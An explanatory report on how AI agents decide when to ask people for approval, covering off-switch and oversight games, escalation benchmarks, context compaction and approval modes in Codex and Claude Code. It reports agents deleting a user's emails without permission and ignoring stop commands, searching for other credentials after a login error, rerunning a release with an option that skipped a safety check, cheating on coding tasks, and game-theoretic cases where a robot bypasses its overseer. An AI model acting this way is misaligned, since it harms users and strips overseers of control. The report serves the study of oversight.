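Penalizing wrong answers restored some of the abstention. In the main comparison, the untrained model abstained on 49% of the questions with missing evidence, and the model trained on exact matches abstained on 1%. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer raised the trained model's rate to about 33%. The full EchoSpec method, which also taught the agent to keep searching when the first results repeated an unsupported claim, reached 38%, but only 21% without the deduction. With a deduction this small, answering scores better on average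 than abstaining whenever the model has more than about a 9% chance of being right, so it's unsurprising that the recovery was partial.

Yang and colleagues also found that a routine step in training can cancel the designer's choice of penalty. A common method has the model attempt each question several times, then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts abstain and the other six are wrong, each abstention scores +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, whether the penalty for an error is a tenth of a point or ten points. When the division was used with a penalty of a tenth of a point, the model was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Removing the division made abstention respond to the penalty again. A developer who has set the right penalties in the reward still has to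 check which threshold the model learned.

### What a borrower pays for staying silent

Economists have studied a similar problem in lending. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a borrower who knows how much a project earned and a lender who can find out only through a costly audit. The borrower announces whether there will be an audit, which is self-triggered escalation. The arrangement works even though the lender never learns the truth without an audit, which makes *d* zero.

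The contract works because a borrower who avoids the audit must pay a fixed sum. Suppose the sum is $100 and an audit costs the borrower $5. If the project earned $150, the borrower pays the $100 and keeps quiet. If it earned only $60, the borrower asks for an audit, which proves the shortfall. The contract then requires a payment of, say, $50.

| Project earned | Borrower's cost if silent | Borrower's cost if audited |
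|---|---|---|
| $150 | $100 | $105 |
| $60 | $100, which the borrower doesn't have | $55 |

Townsend proves that a contract gives the borrower no reason to cheat only if it meets two conditions. The payment without an audit must be the same whatever the project earned, since a borrower who could choose among several payments would always choose the smallest. The payment after an audit plus the cost of the audit must be less than that fixed payment, or the borrower would have no reason to ask for an audit.

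A model usually incurs no penalty for staying silent, so its silence is hard to interpret. A training reward modeled on Townsend's contract could charge the invoice program 95 cents whenever it acts alone, whether or not it is right. If the program asks, the program would pay $1 when the clerk finds its reading right and nothing when the clerk finds it wrong. The expected cost of asking is then *p* dollars, so the program should ask whenever *p* is below 95%. This threshold does not depend on *d*, because nobody needs to find errors in the unescalated cases.

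This calculation demands a lot of the reviewer, who has to judge correctly whether each reading was right. It also assumes that the model can't manipulate the evidence. Unlike Townsend's borrower, who can't change what the project earned, a model could offer a worse reading than its best one to make a question look justified. The model would also need a reward for doing the task well, because otherwise it could avoid the charges by doing nothing.

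*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) gives a related condition for models that can report a task as impossible. The reward for an honest report must exceed the expected reward for a failure that graders are likely to miss, and the developer must check a sample of reports so that the model doesn't give up on tasks it could solve. According to Hochberg, OpenAI's expanded graders will reward models for asking for clarification or stopping safely.

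Townsend also shows that the lender can do better by auditing a random sample of the borrowers who report low earnings. This requires fewer audits but still deters false reports. In Townsend's example, the lender never audits borrowers who report high earnings and pay in full. A developer can't safely skip audits of the cases where a model stays silent if silence carries no penalty for the model, because those cases would then include the undetected errors.

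### The off-switch game

A model might instead care about every harm, whether or not anyone finds it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

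Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the person always judges correctly, the expected values are:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth three times as much as acting because the person removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this goal never loses by waiting for a perfect judge, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

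If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. This falls to 2 when *e* is 40%, and at higher error rates the robot does better for the person by not asking. The break-even error rate equals the robot's own chance of being wrong, because a good action gains as much as a bad one loses. A robot that is 90% sure of the action should stop waiting once the person errs more than 10% of the time, and one that is completely certain should wait only if the person never errs.

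Overconfidence is doubly harmful when the robot decides whether to ask. If it is right 60% of the time but believes it is right 95% of the time, it will bypass a person who is right 90% of the time, even though that person would greatly improve its decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a designer can strengthen the incentive to wait by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but this also makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

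A robot is sometimes right to ignore people with poor judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the mathematics supports deference only to people the robot itself considers competent, and these may not include an operator who wants to correct a mistaken robot.

Real reviewers tend to err toward approval. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of bad actions. If a reviewer refused bad actions at that rate and approved every good one, waiting would be worth about 2.5 points in the example, slightly more than the 2 from acting. An inattentive reviewer does no harm if asking carries no penalty, but if each question lowers the payoff by more than about half a point, the robot should stop asking.

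Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error with a formula in which people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, and assumed that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and the person's errors. The robot's goal is the same in both papers, and that goal gives it a reason to wait.

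Suppose the robot in the example has a different goal, and its payoff counts a bad outcome only if someone finds it, which happens one time in ten. Acting is then worth 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 to the robot, and waiting for a perfect judge is still worth 6. If the person errs with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 6.4*e*, so the robot does better to act once *e* exceeds about 6%, compared with 40% if every bad outcome were found. Uncertainty about what people want therefore gives the robot only a weak reason to ask if its reward leaves out most of the harm it might do.

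### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game from a single decision to a sequence of decisions in which the AI and the person both learn. At each step, an existing, unmodified model proposes an action. An added control layer then chooses whether to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and at the same time the person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

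| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| **AI asks** | The proposed action runs | The person can replace the action or shut the system down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the person can intervene only if the AI asks, so safety depends entirely on the AI's decision to ask. They chose this design to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical and to isolate the AI's own reasons for deferring.

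Under the main theorem, if an AI switches from asking to acting alone in one situation and is no worse off for it, the person is no worse off either. This result requires the game to have a "potential", a single function that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes behavior. It also requires the ask-burden assumption, which is that the person gets no private benefit from being asked.

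The AI's payoff is the potential plus a term that depends only on the person's behavior, so if the AI does at least as well after it stops asking, the potential can't have fallen. The person's payoff is the same potential plus a term that depends only on the AI's behavior. By the ask-burden assumption, this term doesn't fall when the AI stops asking, so the person's payoff can't fall either.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the AI and the person the same reward, as Overman and Bayati do in their experiments. The theorem is then true almost by definition, since anything that raises one payoff raises the other, but giving a real AI that reward is difficult. Overman and Bayati also prove a version for rewards that differ slightly. If the AI's and the person's rewards each differ from a common reward by at most *κ* per step, and each step counts *γ* times as much as the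 one before, the person can lose up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*) when the AI stops asking. With *κ* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.99, this limit is 40 points. Small differences in reward can therefore allow a large loss, at least over a long sequence of decisions.

The shared reward in the experiments deducts a large penalty for every unsafe action and small amounts for each question and each act of oversight. Somebody has to specify which actions are unsafe, and the training environment has to detect every one. If it detected only some, the theorem would still hold for the recorded payoffs, but unrecorded harms could still leave the person worse off. If software could also recognize every unsafe action after deployment, it could block them without waiting for the AI to ask. The method is most useful where developers can label unsafe actions during training but not after deployment, when it depends on the AI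 recognizing similar dangers.

In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained a model to cross a 10-by-12 grid efficiently, then placed lava on its usual route without retraining it. The simulated person could recognize lava but didn't know the way to the goal. When overseeing, this person chose a safe move at random. The penalty was 50 points for entering lava and 0.1 for each question and each act of oversight. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

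In that setting, silence would have been a poor choice even with very low detection. The combined penalty for asking and overseeing was 0.2 points so, ignoring any detour, asking about a step that was sure to land in lava was worthwhile as long as the environment detected more than one violation in 250. The result shows that two learners can coordinate when the penalty for danger is much larger than the penalty for asking, but not what they would do when the penalties are closer.

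The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks from ToolEmu, a collection of scenarios in which an AI assistant uses simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each task into a map of safe and risky steps, with estimated probabilities of harm. Overman and Bayati then used 114 of the tasks to train two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, one to play the AI and one to play the human.

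On the other 30 tasks, averaged over ten training runs, the two models behaved as follows.

| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI asked | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversaw | 99.8% | 2.7% |

This is impressively selective, and it shows that penalties for unsafe actions and needless questions during training can teach a language model when to ask. But the "human" was a model trained on the same reward, and it oversaw almost every risky step. Anthropic's testers were far less attentive. Overman and Bayati call tests with real human overseers important future work. For now, the experiment is better evidence of how an AI learns to ask an attentive partner than of how people and AI systems would oversee each other.

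### When the model expects to be ignored

A model that bears the full loss from every error may still stay silent if it predicts that the person will ignore its question. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses the same four choices as the Oversight Game, but gives the AI private information about the action and the person private information about the value of outcomes.

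Tong's example is a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the stack will probably fall. With a damaged bracket, the retrieval is worth −840 on average to a safety-minded operator. With a sound one, it is worth +430. The operator can't see the sensor readings and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, which makes the expected value of the retrieval:

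0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

If the operator treats the robot's question as a formality, this estimate doesn't change, and the operator approves the retrieval. Asking would lower their shared reward by 100, presumably mostly through lost time and attention, and would achieve nothing. The robot predicts this, so it doesn't ask, and it topples the stack. Because the robot shares the operator's reward and bears the whole loss, neither a conflict of interest nor poor detection explains its silence.

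The result is different if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from a question that the retrieval is worth −840, and stops it. The robot sees a 50% chance that this operator is safety-minded rather than someone who would want the item anyway. When there is a hazard, asking therefore avoids an expected loss of 420 but incurs a loss of 100. Asking would be worthwhile even if the chance of a safety-minded operator were only 12%.

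Tong calculates that an operator who ignores the information in a question should intervene only if the prior chance of a hazard exceeds about 34%. When questions are credible, this threshold no longer applies, because the question reveals the hazard. The guarantee therefore depends on a shared understanding of what a question means. In the game, the operator must choose between trusting and overseeing before learning whether the robot has asked. In most real approval systems, the person sees the request first, so the request is more likely to influence the decision if the person reads it.

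The request doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. Suppose the robot always asks when there is a hazard but also asks in some safe cases. If the chance of a hazard is 30%, an operator who updates correctly should stop the retrieval even if the robot asks in 80% of safe cases, because the prior was already close to the level that justifies stopping. If only 1% of retrievals are hazardous, the robot's requests justify stopping only if it asks in no more than about 2% of safe cases. An agent that asks too often about rare dangers can therefore give people a good reason to approve its requests, which removes its own reason to ask.

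Tong considers two ways out of this situation when the same kind of retrieval comes up repeatedly. In the first, the robot keeps acting and the operator learns from the results. A damaged bracket causes a visible accident 90% of the time, so the operator would usually learn after one retrieval, but only because an accident happened. In the second, the robot asks even though it expects the operator to approve the first retrieval. It loses 100 by asking a question that changes nothing that day, but the operator takes the warning into account from the next round onward. If the robot values each round 90% as much as the one before, asking is better for it than never asking as long as the chance that the operator is safety-minded exceeds about 13%. Both calculations assume that the hazard persists from one round to the next. A robot that meets a different hazard each time would have to build the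 operator's trust in its questions through a record of earlier ones that turned out to be justified.

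## Whether agents ask at the right time

Researchers have studied whether agents ask at the right time, both in ordinary use and in tests where the researchers know in advance when the agent should ask.

### Claude Code in ordinary use

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more often on harder tasks and people interrupted it more often, but the agent's requests increased faster. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software vendor that reported on the study. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

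Anthropic also grouped the most common reasons for each kind of stop.

| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
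| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of the agent's stops required little judgment, since an agent that lacks a password has to ask for it to log in.

Anthropic cautions that these may not be the right moments to stop, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the figures. Claude itself sorted the reasons into groups, and privacy restrictions prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying sessions to check the results.

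When people interrupted to supply missing context or correct the agent, it presumably should have asked first in at least some cases. Interruptions don't reveal every missed escalation, though, because people can interrupt only what they are watching. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed, which fits their higher rate of interruption. Even they interrupted fewer than one turn in ten, and the study can't show in how many of the other turns the agent should have asked a question.

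The agent's own questions probably matter most on difficult work, where people are less involved. Among agents that outside developers built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, but only 67% did on the most complex.

Researchers measure missed escalations with tests in which they plant a reason to ask. These tests and one well-known accident point to four different failures. An agent may not notice that it lacks something. It may have evidence that it is stuck and carry on anyway. It may lose the instruction to ask. Or it may ask badly, for example by asking about the wrong thing or leaving out what the person needs to know. The remedies differ, since an agent that has lost the instruction to ask won't benefit much from a better sense of its own uncertainty.

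### Not noticing the gap

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took tasks that leading models could usually do and removed or muddled some of the information. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries, with 1,131 planted gaps in total, or nearly four per task. In 42% of the gaps, information is missing. For example, one request asks for "overcrowded" schools, but the database doesn't define overcrowding. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, since people disagree about which countries belong to it. The other 22% are contradictory, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in the south.

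The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. A language model plays the human and checks each question against the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the missing information. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without the tool, so few successes can come from lucky guesses.

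They scored the questions on recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that targeted a gap. Ask-F1 combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which uncover a different gap each. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Their ordinary average is 44%, but Ask-F1 is only 14.5%, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

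The table shows how four models did. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts was correct.

| | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
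| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Pass rates fall sharply partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that found each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, would find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once about 36% of the time, close to Opus 4.6's actual pass rate of 39% on database queries. Recall better measures how often agents miss a gap. At the best recall in the table, agents missed about two gaps in five, and at the worst they missed more than four in five.

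The two GPT models had the lowest recall in both domains. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs and found that the GPT models mostly acted confidently on wrong beliefs. In database tasks, 73% to 93% of their tool-use failures were calls to the right tool with the wrong inputs. Access to ask_human barely changed how these models failed, because they seldom detected anything to ask about. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites LHAW, a similar benchmark of 285 underspecified tasks, on which models also differed widely in how they sought clarification.

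Asking every question at the start wouldn't solve the problem, because most of the gaps become visible only after work has begun. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks but no access to the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. By the time an agent can see a gap, it may already have settled on a wrong assumption.

Trinh and colleagues found that training Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks helped. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Even without that final reward, asking a question raised the model's expected score if the question had more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. The researchers had planted the gaps, so training could penalize the model for every one it missed, whereas in ordinary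 training many errors go unnoticed.

On 30 unseen tasks in each domain, the trained model's recall, precision and pass rate all improved. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. That may be right, but both domains used the same tool and the same kinds of planted gap, so the model may partly have learned that tasks in this format usually have a gap.

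Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which lists results as models come out, included these scores in early December 2026.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The list's scores are unlabeled, but they appear to be pass rates across both domains. Opus 4.6 has a higher score in the list than in the original paper, so only comparisons within the list are safe. The best score has about doubled since Opus 4.6, although newer models don't always score higher. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 12 points below the earlier Gemini 4 Argon.

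These scores probably overstate how well the models would ask in ordinary work. The test's instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and to ask about anything it can't resolve. Two-thirds of the tasks are also public, so developers may have trained on them or similar ones. Even so, a rise this large makes it hard to argue that language models are inherently unable to notice what they don't know.

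### Having the evidence and carrying on

Opus 4.6 had a different weakness from the GPT models. In 45% of the failures classed under "alignment", it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this behavior with a benchmark called ImpasseBench. They started with 102 program-repair tasks and introduced one of twelve blockers into the agent's working environment. Six need outside help, such as a source code folder the agent lacks permission to change. Three let the agent edit the program but not test its work, so it should save its changes and report them as unverified. Two are temporary faults that clear if the agent tries again. In the last, the bug the agent is supposed to fix is already absent, and the agent should report that. An agent therefore fails the temporary cases if it escalates at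 the first error, and does badly on the blockers that need outside help if it never escalates.

To judge whether an agent stopped at the right time, Chen and colleagues had to define when it had seen enough. For each blocker, they wrote a hidden card listing the observations and recovery attempts that would justify a conclusion, and software compared every step of the run with the card. For the locked folder, a refused edit is the first sign of trouble, but the evidence is sufficient only once the agent also finds that another account owns the folder or tries and fails to change the permissions. If a software package is missing, the agent must first try to install it. Stopping before the evidence is sufficient counts as a premature handoff. If the blocker needs outside help, continuing to try things after that point counts as over-persistence.

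In Chen and colleagues' study, eight models completed 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps. Agents collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, on average within about eight steps. Yet 33.5% of these runs continued to the step limit. Agents made an average of 39 more tool calls after they had sufficient evidence, although they could end any run by marking the result as unverified. Every unsafe action detected in these runs also came after the evidence was sufficient, so over-persistence can be unsafe as well as wasteful.

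The software checks only what the agent saw, so some of these agents may not have realized they were stuck. Two further experiments help to distinguish agents that did not realize this from agents that did but failed to act.

In the first, Chen and colleagues gave the agent a tool called escalate_to_human and told it to use the tool for lasting faults it couldn't fix itself. They compared matched runs with and without the tool.

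| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Stopped within ten steps of sufficient evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Took an unsafe action after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The agents took just as long to collect the evidence with the tool as without it. This suggests many of them had understood the situation well enough but treated stopping as unacceptable until someone told them otherwise. The agents received the tool and the instructions together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

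The tool's benefit varied greatly between models. The share of runs that used up the budget fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and 65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5.6 models never used up the budget without the tool, but they stopped sooner with it. Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it, and usually marked its work as unverified instead.

The second experiment gave that Qwen model a rule-based monitor that checks the output for patterns, such as a refused edit, another account's ownership and a refused permission change on the same folder. When it finds one, it reminds the agent to consider what work is still possible and offers a partly completed request form. On 102 new tasks, the share of blocked runs in which Qwen escalated rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When Qwen escalated, a script removed the blocker and let it continue, and the share of successful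 repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Qwen's success on tasks without a blocker hardly changed.

The reminder contained only information Qwen had already seen, so the model had apparently been failing to connect it. But Qwen still decided whether to escalate, and in more than half of the blocked runs it didn't. The monitor could instead have sent the request itself, without Qwen's agreement.

### Losing the instruction to ask

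Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, reported in February 2026 that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, had started deleting emails without permission. In the post, reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue describes asking the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

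By Yue's account, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the agent can keep working. The summary left out the instruction to wait. Yue used a phone to tell the agent several times to stop, but it kept running commands until Yue reached the computer and shut it down.

It is uncertain how much the agent deleted. Goldman wrote that it deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails and attributes the account to Yue. The missing instruction may not have been the only cause. Yue, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, described earlier removing every instruction to "be proactive" that turned up in the agent's files, and wondered whether one had survived. According to IBTimes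 UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent later admitted to violating the rule. This admission doesn't show that the agent had the rule available when it acted, because Yue's complaint had just mentioned the lack of approval.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterward, when a user message merely told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent made unapproved deletions in 28 of them (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%). When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so losing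 the rule explains much of the problem but not all of it.

A small test inbox is unlikely to reveal this failure, because it may never trigger compaction. Wang and colleagues also found that summaries of short conversations kept far more rules. In one set of agent conversations, summaries kept about 90% of rules at 10,000 tokens but lost most of them at 100,000. Across their main tests, the summarizing methods kept 17% of rules on average.

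Most of those tests used fairly small open models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.5 rules, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

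Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An instruction to ask before deleting anything belongs with the last two groups. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without that instruction. It can also reread its files to find out what it was building, while the instruction may exist only in the conversation.

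By default, the supervised model often writes this summary, so it influences whether the summary keeps the instruction telling it to ask, even if it isn't trying to avoid oversight. Lost rules don't explain all misbehavior, though. In Salle and colleagues' programming tests, the cheating began before the first compaction.

One remedy is to store the rules separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any lasting rules into a list, and attach the list to each new summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules. When asked to choose between two next steps, agents with the list followed the rules at least 93% of the time, compared with about 54% when they had only the summary. A permission check that the software enforces would be a stronger safeguard, since it works even if the agent forgets the rule.

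### Asking badly

Agents that do ask often ask about the wrong things. In HiL-Bench's software tasks, only 26% of Opus 4.6's questions targeted a gap the researchers had planted. On database queries, Gemini 3.1 Pro found almost as many planted gaps as Opus 4.6, but 64% of its questions didn't target one, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6. Some of these questions may still have been reasonable, because the benchmark counts only planted gaps.

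How much these extra questions matter depends on the costs, which Ask-F1 leaves out. If each question costs $1, the agent that asks 50 questions spends $50 to uncover four of five gaps, while an agent that stops after one question spends $1 to uncover one.

| | Ask-F1 | Net saving if an unresolved gap costs $20 | Net saving if it costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, four gaps found | 14.5% | $80 − $50 = $30 | $40 − $50 = −$10 |
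| One question, one gap found | 33.3% | $20 − $1 = $19 | $10 − $1 = $9 |

The agent that asks fewer questions has more than twice the Ask-F1 in both cases, but it is the worse choice when an unresolved gap costs $20. The calculation is biased toward the agent that asks 50 questions, because it assumes the person answers the last question as carefully as the first.

An agent can also hand over too early. In ten ImpasseBench runs, the escalation tool led an agent to give up on a temporary fault without having changed the program, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were GPT-5.6 Terra's, and its success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7% when it had the tool. The harm was small compared with the reduction in over-persistence, but it might be larger for a firm whose systems often fail briefly and recover.

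Even a well-timed request may be hard to act on. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 requests for help with blockers the agents couldn't remove. It rated 74.1% as giving the recipient enough information to act and the rest as needing some clarification. Nearly all requests explained what was blocked and what help the agent needed, but 35.7% didn't fully describe the agent's progress, such as what it had already changed and whether it had tested the changes. Without that, the person who takes over may have to read the whole run or repeat work.

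Models that asked for help more often did not necessarily write better requests. Kimi K2.5 asked in 82.0% of the runs that needed help, but only 52.7% of its requests were complete enough to act on. Qwen3-Coder-30B seldom asked, but 86.9% of its requests were complete enough. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest, at 92.1%, but it also rated the requests. Although the requests didn't show which model had written them, its ratings may still have favored its own style. Chen and colleagues recommend adding fields for saved changes, unfinished work and test results to the request form, which should be easier than training every model to include them.

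## Approval modes in coding agents

An approval mode is a setting that determines which of an agent's actions need permission and who gives it. Codex and Claude Code both have a mode in which a second model gives or refuses most permissions for the user. In Codex, the second model normally judges an action only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, whereas in Claude Code, software sends actions to the second model whether or not the agent asks.

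Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly sales report keeps failing. The agent finds a long error log and writes a command that would upload it to an outside log-analysis service. The log contains customers' names, and the user has said nothing about sharing it.

### The upload in Codex

Codex has separate settings for what the agent can do and when it must ask for approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent in the standard setup can read files, edit the project folder and run commands there, but has no network access. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces such limits on macOS, Linux and Windows.

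With the network off, the agent can't upload the log from inside the sandbox. The approval policy determines what happens next, and OpenAI lists three common policies.

| Approval policy | When Codex asks | Effect on the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Before any command outside a trusted set | Codex asks before running it |
| On request | When the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox | The agent can ask for network access |
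| Never | Never | The sandbox blocks it, and nobody receives a request |

Under the on-request policy, the agent asks to run the upload. By default, the request goes to the user, but if the user has turned on Auto-review, it goes to a reviewing agent instead. OpenAI gives this reviewer the user's messages, the first agent's visible comments, the relevant commands and their results, and the exact action that needs approval. The reviewer doesn't receive the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information without changing anything, though it rarely does.

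The reviewer then considers how risky the upload is and whether the user authorized it. Under OpenAI's policy, low-risk and medium-risk actions can usually go ahead. High-risk actions can go ahead only if the user has given enough authorization and no rule forbids them. The reviewer denies critical-risk actions. It would probably deny sending customers' names to an unknown service, because the user asked only for a diagnosis. If the user had named the service and asked for the upload, the reviewer might approve the same command.

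After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. It can try a safer alternative, such as analyzing the log on the user's own machine, or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The second limit catches an agent whose denied requests are mixed with approved ones. If the review fails or times out, the upload doesn't run.

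A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but may deny the action again.

Organizations can replace some of these judgements with fixed rules. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own setup. Codex can reach expected websites without asking, can't reach certain blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones, which would probably include the log service. Administrators also require the sandbox to stay on, and users can't override this.

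### Why a separate agent answers

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the agent doing the work is a poor judge of its own requests. Its training rewards finishing the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

Two cases from Anthropic's log of mishaps fit this argument. In one, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and searched the computer's settings for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In the other, a command to release new software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Both agents behaved as though the barrier were a technical fault to fix, though neither case proves that training for task completion was the cause.

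The same pressure could lead an agent to finish the job without filing a request. The sandbox largely prevents this for the upload, but not for actions it permits, such as deleting a script that the user wrote that morning. Codex keeps the project's version history read-only, so the user can recover anything already saved there, but that may not include the new script.

### What Auto-review catches

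Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions included seven denials. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of them and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted a user for all 720 requests, so interruptions fell by a factor of 240, close to the company's general estimate of 200.

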